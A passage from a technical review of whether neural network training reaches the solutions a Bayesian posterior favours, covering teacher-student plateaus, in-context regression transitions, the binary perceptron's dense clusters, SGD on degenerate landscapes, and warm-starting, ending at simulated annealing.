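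In simulations with a learning rate of 0.1 and k = d up to 560, waiting times for activations with r from 3 to 6 followed the fixed-rate law. The derivation isn't a proof because it assumes, for example, that interactions with other neurons don't cancel or reverse the growth on average. Zhou and colleagues checked this assumption numerically.

They also found that SGD noise does less harm than a simple estimate suggests. When noise disturbs the linear and quadratic parts that the student has already learned, training quickly corrects them, which removes much of the noise that would otherwise build up in the overlaps. For ReLU, they estimate that this effect, which they call quadratic shielding, raises the highest usable learning rate by a factor of about 75, but it doesn't change the power of k.

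A student that leaves the plateau may still not fully match the teacher. Apart from its linear term, ReLU's polynomial expansion has only even terms, which give the same value for a neuron and its negative. Some student neurons therefore align with the negative of a teacher neuron and stay that way, leaving the student with a worse solution than the teacher's. Students with tanh or ELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, don't get stuck like this.

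### What accounts for the difference

The supply of examples is the most likely reason one group found exponential waits and the other a power law, though the optimisers, the ratio of width to input dimension and the small amount of label noise also differed. The target function can't explain the difference, because both groups studied ReLU teachers with Gaussian weights. Fixing the read-outs can't explain it either, because both groups fixed them at 1 in at least one set of experiments. Training the read-outs as well would leave the posterior's preference unchanged, since they add only k unknowns to the existing kd, but Barbier and colleagues found that it changes how Adam learns.

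Adam reused a fixed set of 5d² examples. A single pass through that many examples would end at about the point where SGD finishes learning the quadratic part. For ReLU, SGD with fresh examples uses at least about k³ examples before it begins to match neurons. Both results are therefore compatible with a statistical-computational gap when n is proportional to d².

A rough estimate from the scalings of Zhou and colleagues shows why reusing examples could matter. For ReLU, one example pushes an overlap in a random direction by about d^(−3/2), while the average push towards a match is only about d^(−7/2). Averaging over d² examples reduces the random push to d^(−5/2), which is d times larger than the push towards a match. Fresh examples keep averaging the random push away, but a fixed set repeats it on every pass. By this estimate, the push towards a match becomes as large as the random one only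 after about d⁴ examples, which agrees with the k⁴ law.

This doesn't prove that reuse causes the exponential wait. Reusing a batch can also help, as it did for the cubic target of Dandi and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues leave open how reuse affects specialisation. If the estimate is right, the universal solution traps a network that trains on d² fixed examples, while the same network trained on fresh examples is still descending, but takes a long time. Training one ReLU student repeatedly on fixed sets of d², d³ and d⁴ examples would test this by showing whether the exponential wait disappears as the data set grows.

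## In-context regression: a general solution that appears first and may not last

In the teacher-student problem, training stalls in a solution that predicts worse than the one the posterior favours. In-context regression also has two competing solutions, but the one that appears first works on more problems, despite its higher training loss. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the input, as language models do with examples in a prompt, without any change to the weights. Researchers study this in a controlled setting by training small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on linear regression.

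Each training sequence follows a linear rule defined by a list w of D numbers. The network receives pairs of x and y, where y = w · x + noise, and has to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs. The rule for each sequence comes from a fixed set of M rules, which the researchers draw from a standard normal distribution before training. The inputs and noise are new in every sequence, so no sequence repeats.

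### Ridge regression and the rule-remembering estimator

The first solution is ridge regression, which estimates the rule from the pairs alone:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X and y hold the earlier pairs and σ² is the variance of the noise. This works for any rule. The second solution stores the M training rules and averages them, with more weight on those that fit the pairs:

ŵ = Σ pₘwₘ, where pₘ ∝ exp(−(squared error of rule m on the pairs) / 2σ²)

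Suppose D = 1, the training rules are 1 and −1, and σ² = 0.25. Given the pair x = 1, y = 0.8, ridge gives 0.64 and the rule-remembering estimator gives 0.997. If the true rule is 1, the rule-remembering estimate is much closer. But if the true rule is 0.3 and the pair is x = 1, y = 0.3, ridge is closer, giving 0.24 while the rule-remembering estimator gives 0.83.

The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probability given the pairs. In training, only M rules are possible and all are equally likely, so by Bayes' rule these probabilities are the weights pₘ. No predictor can have a lower expected training loss than the average with these weights. Ridge is the same kind of average for a rule newly drawn from the normal distribution, so it is the best predictor for new rules.

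The rule-remembering estimator's advantage shrinks as M grows. With D = 8 and σ² = 0.25, each pair gives at most about 2.5 bits of information about the rule. Identifying one of 64 rules (6 bits) therefore takes at least three pairs, and identifying one of 32,768 (15 bits) takes at least six. Ridge needs about eight pairs to estimate eight numbers, whatever M is.

Both estimators are Bayesian in that they infer the rule behind one sequence. The posterior over the network's weights is separate from this inference, and which estimator it favours depends on complexity as well as loss.

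### A threshold in the number of rules

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained eight-layer transformers on rules of eight numbers each, with up to 16 pairs per sequence. A standard run had 500,000 steps of 256 sequences, or 128 million sequences. When trained on up to about 64 rules, the networks matched the rule-remembering estimator and did badly on new rules. With more rules, they moved towards ridge and eventually did about as well as ridge on new rules.

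Raventós and colleagues looked for a threshold by testing the effect of more training data at each M. Doubling the number of sequences moved the network away from ridge with 1,024 to 16,384 rules, but closer to ridge with 32,768 or more. It moved closer even though each rule had already appeared in thousands of sequences and the other estimator still had the lower loss.

The transformer might just be remembering the rules imprecisely. To test this, they blurred each rule in the rule-remembering estimator into a small cloud, choosing the width that worked best on new rules, but the transformer still did better than the blurred estimator.

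A smaller network with four layers had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, and eight times as much data did not move it. With up to 1,024 rules, this network came closest to ridge at a step proportional to M^0.47 and then moved away. By that formula, it should have turned away from ridge about 1.9 times as late with 4,096 rules as with 1,024, but it kept approaching ridge until training ended at 2 million steps. This is evidence that the threshold isn't caused only by stopping training too early, but the learning rate fell to zero over the run, which may have frozen the network before it could turn away.

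### Ridge behaviour that fades

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, followed the rise and fall of ridge in more detail. Their main network had two layers and 2.65 million weights. They trained it for 150,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each, with σ² = 0.125 and no weight decay. They varied M from 1 to 32,768 across runs, and also trained one network with a new rule for every sequence.

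| Rules M | Step with the lowest loss on new rules | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Rule-remembering |
| 64 | 9,200 | Rule-remembering |
| 128 | 14,700 | Rule-remembering |
| 256 | 29,700 | In between |
| 362 | 28,300 | Ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | Ridge |

Networks trained on very few rules went straight to the rule-remembering solution. Those trained on 16 to 128 rules first approached ridge and then moved away from it, while those trained on 362 or more stayed close to ridge. With 182 and 256 rules, the loss was still falling slowly when training stopped.

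Carroll and colleagues explain this with the free-energy formula. Let Δℓ be the amount by which ridge's loss exceeds that of the rule-remembering solution, and Δλ the amount by which its LLC is lower. If the constants are equal, the posterior favours ridge while

n Δℓ < Δλ log n

and then switches. With few rules, the rule-remembering solution should have both the lower loss and the lower LLC, so the posterior never favours ridge. With more rules, Δℓ shrinks and Δλ should grow, so the switch comes later.

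The loss measurements fit this account. The difference in loss between the two ideal estimators shrank as M grew, and the trained networks had losses close to those of the estimators they resembled. The estimated LLC of networks that ended in the rule-remembering solution rose with M and overtook the ridge network's LLC at about the value of M where ridge began to appear temporarily.

But above 32 rules the estimate levelled off, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks only partly implement the estimator. With 362 or more rules, no network ended in the rule-remembering solution, so they could not measure its LLC. That leaves one part of the explanation untested, namely that ridge persists because its rival is much more complex.

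They also acknowledge a larger gap, which is that the formula describes a posterior, not training. They attribute its apparent relevance to training to an "as-yet-unknown principle". Taken literally, the formula predicts that ridge should always be replaced eventually. They consider several reasons this might not happen, including limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the network's ability to change, and a real difference between training and Bayesian inference, but reach no conclusion. Storage alone seems unlikely to be the limit, since 362 rules take only 2,896 numbers to store.

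### Did the posterior favour ridge when the network did?

A rough calculation for 128 rules suggests that it did not. Given four, five, six or seven pairs, ridge leaves four, three, two or one of the rule's eight directions undetermined, and each undetermined direction adds about 1 to its expected squared error. The rule-remembering estimator has usually identified the rule by then. These four positions alone bring the loss gap, averaged over the 16 predictions in a sequence, above 0.5.

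If the likelihood uses the true noise variance, 0.125, that gap amounts to at least 32 nats per sequence. By step 14,700, when the network was best on new rules, it had trained on 15 million sequences, so the better fit had an advantage of at least 480 million nats. The LLC can't exceed half the number of weights, or 1.3 million, so the complexity term could offset at most 22 million nats. The constants would have to offset the rest, about 170 nats per weight.

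If we leave out the constants, the posterior would have switched by about step 530 even with the largest possible Δλ. The formula is unreliable at such small n, but the margin at step 14,700 is so large that this hardly matters. For most of the time that the network resembled ridge, the posterior for the sequences it had trained on almost certainly favoured the other solution. Carroll and colleagues use the formula only to predict the order of events, which this calculation doesn't contradict, but it does mean that the posterior cannot set the timing.

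### The equilibrium reading

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, fitted the timing with a formula similar to that of Carroll and colleagues. They treat the network's output as a weighted average of the two estimators. After training on N sequences, the log odds of the rule-remembering estimator are

γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK^β

Here ΔL is the gap in loss, and ΔK^β is the difference between the two estimators' complexities after each is raised to the power β. Each estimator's complexity is estimated as the compressed size of the code and data it needs. The values of α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained networks. The fitted formula explained 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions on linear regression, including under conditions left out of the fit.

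An ordinary posterior has no α or γ, because every sequence counts in full. Wurgaft and colleagues derive the discount from the way loss falls during training, and say the fitted values depend on the network's learning dynamics. Their formula therefore describes a preference that develops at the speed of training. The good fit supports a trade-off between loss and complexity, but it can't show whether ridge wins because it is favoured or because it is quicker to learn.

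The same order can arise without a race. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied the same task with kernel regression, which keeps its features fixed and finds its solution in a single calculation. As the number of training sequences grew, the fitted function first captured the average rule, then came close to ridge, and finally approached the rule-remembering estimator. They show that keeping only the terms of the rule-remembering estimator up to degree three gives roughly ridge.

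Kernel regression gives the mean prediction of a Gaussian-process posterior, so here the Bayesian prediction itself moves from ridge to the rule-remembering solution as n grows. On this account, ridge is an early stage of learning the rule-remembering solution, and the two need not be separate phases. Turnbull and Simon also found that transformers took much longer to memorise the same number of training rules when the rules' distribution was closer to Gaussian.

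In a related task, the amount of data does predict when real transformers specialise. In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) trained transformers on documents of random words, each drawn from one of D topics, where a topic is a list of K word probabilities. An ideal learner must see many more words than there are topic probabilities (D × K) before it can make full use of the topics. The amount of data needed to learn a general solution, which only counts the words in the current document, doesn't depend on D. The transformers matched both predictions, which had no fitted parameters.

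In regression, by contrast, a shortage of data does not explain the delay. Carroll and colleagues' transformer had only 1,024 numbers to learn for 128 rules, yet it was still closest to ridge regression after 15 million sequences.

### The kinetic reading

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, propose a race between two parts of the network. In their classification task, a sequence contains 100 labelled items followed by an unlabelled copy of one of them. The attention part can find the original and copy its label, while the feedforward part can memorise the labels of all K items in the training pool.

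In their model the two parts add their outputs and learn almost independently, except that whichever part learns first removes most of the loss, and so most of the gradient the other part needs. The time to learn copying is proportional to the sequence length and doesn't depend on K, while the time to memorise grows like K^0.7. The model therefore learns copying first when K is large enough, and the threshold K should grow like the sequence length to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The measured power was 1.41.

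The threshold was near 10,000 items. The feedforward part could memorise 50,000, so its capacity did not set the threshold. At 9,666 items, the model learned copying early with some random seeds and never with others, and few runs fell in between. Once the model had learned copying, it continued to memorise, but very slowly. Copying later faded only when Nguyen and Reddy applied stronger weight decay to the attention part than to the rest.

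Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that in-context learning gave way to a hybrid strategy that uses both the context and stored information. The hybrid shares some of its circuits with in-context learning, and in-context learning could not develop quickly without the hybrid. An account based only on competition between the two strategies leaves out this cooperation. They also found a set-up in which in-context learning lasts.

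In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a network on sequences from K Markov chains, which are random processes where each state depends only on the one before. They found evidence for two thresholds in K. Below about 94 chains, the network memorised the chains and never learned the best general solution. Above that number, it learned the general solution first and memorised later. The extra time before memorisation grew like (7,000 − K)^(−2), so it would be 25 times as long at 6,300 chains as at 3,500. They attribute the second threshold, at about 7,000 chains, to limited capacity.

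To test the lower threshold, Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general circuit by shrinking some of its gradients, without changing the network or the data. The threshold roughly doubled even though the posterior stayed the same, which is strong evidence that learning speed decides the outcome at that threshold. It doesn't follow that speed also decides when the general solution fades, or that regression has the same two thresholds.

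### Experiments that could separate the readings

| Experiment | If ridge wins because the posterior favours it | If ridge wins because it is faster |
|---|---|---|
| Train for longer on a fixed set of sequences | Ridge stays | Ridge may still fade |
| Start from rule-remembering weights | The network moves to ridge, given enough noise | The network stays |
| Slow only the learning of ridge | Same final solution, reached later | Ridge needs more rules to win |
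| Train many seeds near the threshold | Similar outcomes | Two distinct groups |

In the regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues and by Carroll and colleagues, every step used new sequences, so training time and n grew together. Raventós and colleagues partly separated them by training with batches of 128, 256 and 512 for 1 million, 500,000 and 250,000 steps, which kept the total number of sequences the same. The final networks behaved alike, so the result depended on the number of sequences rather than the number of steps. That counts against a race timed in steps, but not against one timed in examples, which could happen if gradient noise limits its speed.

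A better test would fix the set of sequences and train on it repeatedly. The posterior would then stay the same, so if ridge appeared and later faded, a change in which solution the posterior favours could not be the cause. The set would have to be large, because memorisation would confound the result, and *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds that even a simplified one-layer model memorises its training examples when there are too few.

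For the second experiment, a researcher could train a network on 128 rules until it memorises them, then gradually increase the number of rules to 512. If the network returned to ridge, that would be good evidence that training favours ridge at 512 rules. If it kept the memorised solution, the evidence would be weaker, because a network can stay at a lower-loss solution whether or not the posterior favours it. A difference between this network and one trained on 512 rules from the start would be hysteresis, as in the deep linear networks with weight decay.

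The closest existing measurement is of the barrier between the two solutions. Raventós and colleagues averaged the weights of small networks trained on M rules with those of networks trained on unlimited rules, and compared the loss of the average with the losses of the two originals. The average was much worse below 8,192 rules and nearly as good above that. The higher loss shows a barrier on the straight line between the networks, but a curved path might avoid it. The barrier also shrank somewhat above the small network's threshold of 2,048 to 4,096 rules, rather than at it.

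Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about long training with many tasks. In a simpler setting, where the network estimates the mix of balls in an urn, they saw a slow drift towards memorisation even at high diversity. They predict that the time until the memorising solution takes over grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, M. In a run of limited length, this could look like a threshold. The turning times in regression grew more slowly than M, but they mark when a network starts to leave the ridge solution, not when it is halfway to the memorising one.

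### Does the sequence fit Ostwald's rule?

The sequence fits Ostwald's rule only if the posterior already favoured the other solution when ridge developed. That seems to be the case for 128 rules, because the rough calculation puts the switch in the posterior's preference within the first 530 steps, long before the network was closest to ridge. The favoured solution replaced ridge later.

The comparison requires two distinct phases, but Turnbull and Simon's account does not. The comparison also does not show what held the network near ridge, because the two solutions would appear in the same order whether the cause was a barrier or a slow descent. With 362 or more rules, the network did not reach the second stage within 150,000 steps. Those runs missed a favoured phase if the network has weights that implement the rule-remembering solution well enough to beat ridge. Otherwise, ridge was the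 best solution available to it.

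## Where training ends although the posterior has little mass there

Training can also end reliably among solutions that make up a vanishing share of the posterior. The clearest example is the binary perceptron, a network with N weights that can each be only +1 or −1. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. It must assign each of αN random patterns to one of two classes, and the correct classes are also chosen at random. A solution is a set of weights that classifies every pattern correctly. If the prior is uniform over all weight settings and the likelihood is zero for any setting that makes an error, the posterior is uniform over the solutions.

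With 1,001 weights and 400 patterns, each pattern rules out half of the settings on average. That leaves about 2⁶⁰¹ solutions, or 10¹⁸¹.

### Isolated solutions and dense clusters

Nearly all of these solutions are isolated. In a typical one, roughly 20 of the 400 patterns have a total so close to zero that flipping a single weight can reverse its sign. Each flip has about an even chance of reversing any one of these totals, so the chance that it reverses none is about one in a million. With only 1,001 weights to flip, there is probably no other solution one flip away. *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses* (2014) used the replica method to calculate that solutions are isolated and far apart at any fixed α above zero. A search that changes a few weights at a time should therefore get trapped.

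Yet several simple algorithms find solutions in a time that grows almost in proportion to N. Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015), in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, examined the solutions that these algorithms return. A random walk that stepped only from solution to solution could travel a long way from them, so they were not isolated. To describe such regions, Baldassi and colleagues defined the local entropy, which later became the basis for new optimisers:

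S(d) = (1/N) log 𝒩(W, d)

𝒩(W, d) is the number of solutions that differ from the solution W in a fraction d of the weights. Solutions with a large 𝒩(W, d) are crowded, but an ordinary average over solutions misses them because they are rare. The researchers therefore gave each solution a weight of 𝒩(W, d) to the power y. Suppose 𝒩(W, d) is 1 for a million solutions and 1,000 for a single crowded one. The crowded solution has a thousandth of the others' combined weight when y = 1 and a thousand times their combined weight when y = 3.

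At large y, the calculation shows regions where solutions are so dense that the local entropy near the centre is almost what it would be if every weight setting were a solution. These regions exist at every α below the capacity, the ratio above which there are no solutions.

| Patterns per weight, α | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 0.0001 | A fast algorithm reaches a huge connected cluster | Proof |
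| 0.69 to 0.75 | The best simple algorithms reach their limits | Simulation |
| About 0.77 | The dense regions seem to break apart | Replica calculation |
| 0.833 | Solutions run out | Proof |

For decades, the capacity was itself an unproven replica prediction. *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (Huang, 2024) proved the upper bound subject to a numerical condition, and *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (2026) completed the proof for Gaussian patterns with computer assistance.

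Isolation was first proved for the symmetric binary perceptron, in which every total must stay within a fixed distance of zero. Perkins and Xu (2021), in *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron*, proved under one assumption that its typical solutions are isolated, with every other solution a distance proportional to N away. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (2026) proved isolation for the ordinary version. Together with *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026), this implies that any reliable algorithm whose output changes little when the data change slightly must find atypical solutions. Intuitively, a small change in the data destroys an isolated solution, and the nearest replacement is far away. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for online algorithms.

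Nobody has proved this picture at the ratios where the algorithms work, or shown that the algorithms fail exactly where the large connected clusters disappear.

### Why a rare region can be the usual destination

In *Binary perceptron*, Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved that both versions have a connected cluster stretching across almost the whole space of weight settings when α is small enough, and gave an algorithm that reaches it. For the ordinary version, their construction works up to an α of about 0.0001, such as 100 patterns with a million weights.

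The algorithm first sets about 875,000 weights arbitrarily. Each pattern's total, counted as positive if it has the right sign, is then random and typically within about 1,000 of zero. The algorithm next sets each of the other 125,000 weights to the value that raises the total for most patterns. For a given pattern, about 54% of these choices raise its total and the rest lower it, for a net gain of about 10,000. Further rounds help raise any totals that are still too low.

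Fewer than one solution in 10⁶²⁰ has all 100 totals above 5,000, but the vote almost always produces one that does. The region is connected because these totals are so large. Flipping one weight changes a total by only 2, so the neighbours of such a solution are solutions too.

Almost no runs end at the isolated solutions, even though there are many of them. If a search could find an isolated solution only by starting within ten flips of it, then in the example with 1,001 weights, only about one starting point in 10⁹⁷ would be close enough to reach any of them. Nearly every successful run can end in a region with far fewer solutions if information available far from that region can guide the search toward it.

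Whether this counts as missing the Bayes-favoured phase depends on how one groups the solutions. The isolated solutions together hold nearly all the posterior mass, so if they count as one phase, the search misses the favoured phase. But if each connected set of solutions is its own phase, a cluster with exponentially many solutions has far more mass than any single isolated one, so the search has not missed a phase with more mass.

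Nor does it lose accuracy. Baldassi and colleagues also studied labels produced by a teacher perceptron, where one can measure errors on new patterns. The teacher is itself isolated, yet the algorithms' solutions predicted it better than typical solutions did. The error rate is

error = (1/π) arccos(R)

where R is the overlap with the teacher, equal to 1 for a perfect match. If typical solutions have R = 0.5, each is wrong on a third of new patterns. Averaging all the solutions cancels much of their disagreement and gives an overlap of √0.5, for an error of a quarter. A solution in a dense region behaves somewhat like this average, although the average itself was still more accurate.

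### Noise that vanishes on a degenerate set

Gradient training can also stop somewhere because its noise disappears there. The experiments on small loss landscapes discussed earlier with the pentagon used networks with one or two weights. Each network computes f(x) = Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial, and the labels are pure noise, so the best networks have Q(w) = 0. Up to constants, the loss is Q(w)².

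For such a network, the gradient on any batch is a multiple of the slope of Q. Where that slope is zero, the gradient is exactly zero on every batch, so neither the average gradient nor noise can move the parameters. The one-way rank jumps in deep linear networks have a related cause.

The last column below shows how the posterior odds of the most degenerate point over the alternatives grow. The growth follows from the volumes of low-loss weights.

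| Loss | What SGD did | Growth of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴ | Left the sharp minimum for the degenerate one | n^(1/4) |
| (w + w₀)⁴(w − w₀)⁶ | Stayed in the minimum it reached first | n^(1/12) |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | Crept along the line w₁ = 0 towards the origin | n^(1/6) |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | Stopped where it reached the line | log n |

In the third landscape, Q still has a slope on the line, so the noise persists and SGD can zigzag towards the origin. By a rough calculation, the distance to the origin eventually falls as one over the square root of the number of steps. So getting ten times closer takes a hundred times as many steps, which fits the slowdown in the experiments.

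In the first landscape, at a learning rate of 0.01, SGD left the sharp minimum at a steady rate only when w₀ was above about 1.6. This may be due to overshooting more than noise. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2, and the threshold is w₀ = 1.58 according to the gradient formula given with the experiments. Overshooting would also explain why batch size made little difference.

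SGD got stuck only in the second and fourth landscapes, where the posterior's preference is very weak. In the second, a thousand times more data multiplies the odds for the more degenerate minimum by only 1.8. So at realistic sample sizes, SGD did not necessarily stop where the posterior has little mass.

### A posterior corrected for accessibility

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, tried to calculate how the posterior and the distribution of SGD's endpoints differ. They treat late training as diffusion through a porous material, where the low-loss weights are the pores, and dead ends and bottlenecks slow the movement down. In their theory, the distance after t steps is

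R ∝ t^(1/d_walk), with d_walk = 2λ/d_s

Here λ is the LLC and d_s is the spectral dimension, which describes how quickly SGD spreads through the low-loss volume. Ordinary diffusion has d_walk = 2. The diffusion coefficient is D = ξ^(2 − d_walk), where ξ is the distance over which they average out small irregularities. If SGD settles into a steady state within a region, its distribution there is

p(w) ∝ exp(−γL(w)/D)

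where γ sets the strength of the pull towards lower loss. With γ = 1, raising p(w) to the power nD and multiplying by the prior gives the posterior. So within the region SGD samples a tempered posterior, with a temperature that depends on how freely it can move.

They measured λ and the distance travelled in several networks. For a language model with a million weights, λ was 32 and d_s was 21.4, so a thousand times as many steps would take it about ten times as far, whereas ordinary diffusion would take it 32 times as far. For the image classifier ResNet18, λ was 72 and d_s was only 0.57, so the same increase in steps would add less than 3% to the distance.

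These measurements support the claim that the networks move slowly, but they don't test the formula linking that movement to λ. Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated d_s from λ and the measured movement, so the formula holds by construction. For the same reason, their check that d_s stays below λ is equivalent to checking that the networks moved more slowly than in ordinary diffusion.

To test the tempered posterior, they trained 500 small networks on 512 points from two interlocking crescents. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared each cluster's share of SGD runs with its share of samples from Langevin dynamics. SGD favoured one cluster more than the sampler did, but after the correction the two distributions almost agreed, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. However, they chose ξ by scanning for a good match between the theory and the SGD runs, and they started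 the sampler from SGD solutions with low loss and low LLC. The sampler was therefore unlikely to find a region that the posterior favours but SGD had missed.

The theory has the same limitation. It describes a steady state inside a region where λ is roughly constant, if such a state exists, and doesn't predict how SGD divides its runs between regions. It also uses a single number for noise that differs by direction. The proof justifies this by making the learning rate small or the batch large, but that shrinks the noise in every direction by the same factor. Directions with no noise, like those that held SGD in the small landscapes, therefore remain a problem.

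### Do SGD and Bayesian sampling choose the same functions?

The strongest evidence that training often does follow the posterior comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler?* by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021). They trained a network a million times to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images and stopping each run as soon as the network fitted them all. They recorded how each network labelled 100 test images, and treated each distinct list of labels as a function. For comparison, they drew a million functions from a Gaussian-process approximation to the posterior.

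Of about 10³⁰ possible functions, 913 appeared in both samples. These made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The average test errors were also close, at 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

The agreement is less surprising than it would be if all 10³⁰ functions were plausible, because most test images are easy. If only ten of the 100 images were in doubt, only 1,024 functions would be plausible. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were roughly independent, so much of the agreement may arise because both methods tend to misclassify the same images.

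They suggest that the agreement arises because training tends to reach functions with much more posterior mass from more starting points. The solution that training reaches first would then usually be the one the posterior favours. They don't attribute the agreement to SGD reaching equilibrium, which would be implausible for runs that stop at the first perfect fit.

Randomising 20% of the training labels largely removed the agreement between training and the posterior. The functions found by both methods still made up 99.3% of the posterior samples but only 24.3% of the training runs, so about three-quarters of the runs ended in functions that never appeared in the posterior sample. Test error was 13.4% for training and 5.8% for the posterior.

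Later experiments compared trained networks with random networks that fit the data. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) sampled weights at random and kept only those networks with no training errors. With at most 32 training examples, these networks generalised worse than those trained by SGD. Yang and colleagues, who estimated volumes with much larger training sets, found that typical low-loss networks often generalised as well as trained ones.

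Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, explored the sizes in between, using networks with binary weights. They estimated how many weight settings that fit the training data have each test accuracy. With a uniform prior and no errors allowed, the most common accuracy is that of a typical posterior sample. Results for their smallest network, trained on all the examples at once, were:

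| Data | Training images | Typical solution | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% |

As in the binary perceptron, training found solutions that were both rare and better than typical. Pakman and colleagues emphasise that the gap in error shrinks with more data, which would reconcile the two earlier results. But both error rates also fell, and the ratio between them rose on digits. With 30 images, the typical solution had 1.7 times the error of the trained network, and with 600 it had 2.2 times. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, so it is unclear whether the advantage of training would disappear with more data.

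Even if training and posterior sampling produced exactly the same functions, they could produce different weights. A function's posterior probability is the total probability of all the weight settings that produce it, and training might reach only a small and unusual subset of them. For example, suppose a ReLU unit has one input weight and one output weight, both equal to 1. Multiplying the first by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but lowers the log posterior density by 49 nats under a standard normal prior.

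According to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), real training is unlikely to sample from the posterior over weights. Langevin dynamics would do so in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time, and SGD also departs from the posterior on small scales. The Gaussian-process comparison can't settle this, because it describes the outputs of very wide networks, not their weights. Two networks that label the same 100 images identically could still belong to different phases.

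## Annealing, warm restarts and optimisers that seek dense regions

A network that trains on half of its data before it sees the rest can end up less accurate than one that trains on all the data from the start. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained image classifiers on a random half of the training images until they converged, and then continued on the full set. For comparison, they trained other networks on the full set from new random weights. With the Adam optimiser, accuracy on held-out images was:

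| Data and model | New random weights | Half the data first |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, residual network | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100, residual network | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| House numbers, residual network | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| House numbers, three-layer network | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The posterior does not depend on the order of the data. If the first part has n₁ examples and the second n₂, the posterior is

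p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n₁L₁(w)) · exp(−n₂L₂(w))

and multiplying the factors in either order gives the same result. Bayesian inference could take the two parts one at a time, as long as it carried the whole distribution forward. A warm start carries forward a single set of weights.

Because the two procedures give different results on the same data, they cannot both be sampling the posterior. The accuracies don't show which one is further from it, since a typical posterior sample can generalise worse than a trained network. The experiment is therefore good evidence of path dependence, but not yet of kinetic trapping. Accuracy hardly dropped for logistic regression, as expected, since its loss has no separate valleys where training could get stuck.

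Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap, but those runs took about as long as training from new weights. Their final weights also correlated little with the first-stage weights, so the runs retained little of what was learned in the first stage.

### Shrinking the weights

Ash and Adams proposed a remedy called shrink and perturb. Before training on new data, it changes every weight once:

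w ← λw + noise, with λ between 0 and 1

(This λ is a shrinkage factor, not the LLC.) They tested it on a residual network that received CIFAR-10 images 1,000 at a time. With λ = 0.6 and a little noise, the network matched the accuracy of one retrained from new weights at every stage, and it trained much faster.

Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident. In a three-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight by 0.6 multiplies the outputs by 0.6³, or 0.216. The ranking of the outputs stays the same, but if the correct one of two classes led by 10, its lead falls to 2.16. The probability of the wrong class rises from 0.00005 to 0.10, and the example's gradient at the output grows about 2,300 times. Before the shrinking, the new images produced much larger gradients than the old ones, but afterwards the gradients were closer in size.

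This suggests that the obstacle is partly that the loss has little slope on examples the network already fits, so the remedy's success is not evidence that the network crossed an energy barrier. Adding a lot of noise without shrinking the weights also evened out the gradients, but it damaged what the network had learned, lengthened training and did not fully close the gap.

Later experiments support shrink and perturb. In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025), it sometimes did better than new weights on VGG-16, a larger image classifier. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) applies it to growing a language model from 32 million to 286 million weights. Adding noise worked much better than only filling the new positions with zeros, which makes sense because a unit whose weights are all zero receives no gradient.

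*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) describes warm-started networks as trapped in a basin that generalises badly. The accuracies alone don't establish this, because two networks in the same basin can also differ in accuracy. The paper also finds that networks lose less of their ability to learn when the data change gradually.

### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing is the oldest of the methods for escaping an energy barrier. It proposes a small random change to the weights and accepts it if the loss falls. If the loss rises by Δ, it accepts the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), and it lowers the temperature T as the run proceeds. A version that uses gradients is

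w ← w − η∇L(w) + √(2ηT) · ε

where η is the step size and ε is fresh Gaussian noise.

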